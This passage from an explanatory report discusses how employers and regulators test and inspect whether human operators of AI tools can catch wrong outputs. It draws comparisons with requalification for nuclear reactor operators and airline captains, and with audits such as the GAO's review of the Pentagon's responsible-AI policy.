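| US reactor operators | Operating test and written examination | Every year and every two years | Programme must inform operators of the change |
| US airline captains | Proficiency check | Every 12 months, with a check or simulator training every six | Training on the differences |

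Information is easy to provide and document. An employer can record who attended a lecture, but attendance does not show whether those people would reject a wrong output. A test can show this if it includes enough wrong outputs.

Suppose one operator accepts 20% of a tool's wrong outputs and another accepts 5%, as in the Berlin experiment on early failures. If a test contains one wrong output, the first operator has an 80% chance of passing and the second 95%, so the test barely distinguishes them. If it contains 20 wrong outputs and allows two mistakes, the first has about a 21% chance of passing and the second about 92%. But if the tool is normally wrong five times in 100, a test with 20 wrong outputs would need 400 cases to match that error rate. An examiner could use fewer correct outputs, at the risk of making everyone unusually suspicious. Planting the errors in ordinary work over several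 months, as the ICO's mystery shopping would allow, avoids this problem but takes longer and needs safeguards so that nobody acts on the false data.

Fixed intervals suit nuclear plants and aircraft partly because their equipment changes slowly. If a company updates an AI tool every six weeks and tests its staff once a year, they will go through eight or nine updates between tests. Checking each update for changes that affect the operator then matters more than keeping to a fixed schedule. Annual simulator sessions would also be hard to justify for every office worker who uses a chatbot, whereas reactor operators are few and their mistakes could be catastrophic.

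### Whether the required training takes place

The long safety records of airlines and nuclear plants can't show how much recurrent testing contributes, because those industries also changed their equipment, procedures and incident reporting. But US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff observe requalification examinations and review the results, so they can check that the tests happen and find plants whose crews are failing.

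Inspection does not guarantee that a course covers the right skills. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA could not readily tell how often airline pilots flew by hand, and had not made sure that airlines trained them adequately to monitor automation. These pilots had attended recurrent training throughout. The survey of pilots who did not follow a collision warning also suggests this, since nearly all of them had been trained on it.

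There is much less to inspect for AI rules. The EU portal data.europa.eu describes a repository of AI literacy practices that Commission staff compiled through two surveys. Employers can borrow ideas from it, but organisations that volunteer their practices are probably more active than most, and readers cannot tell from a collection of examples how many organisations have no training at all.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, examined the Pentagon's wider policy on responsible AI in October 2026. Eisner (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that, according to officials, projects did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office overseeing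 the policy had filled only three of its 10 posts by February. Neither finding measures how many operators have had training or how well they perform, and the vacancies would make it hard for the office to find out.
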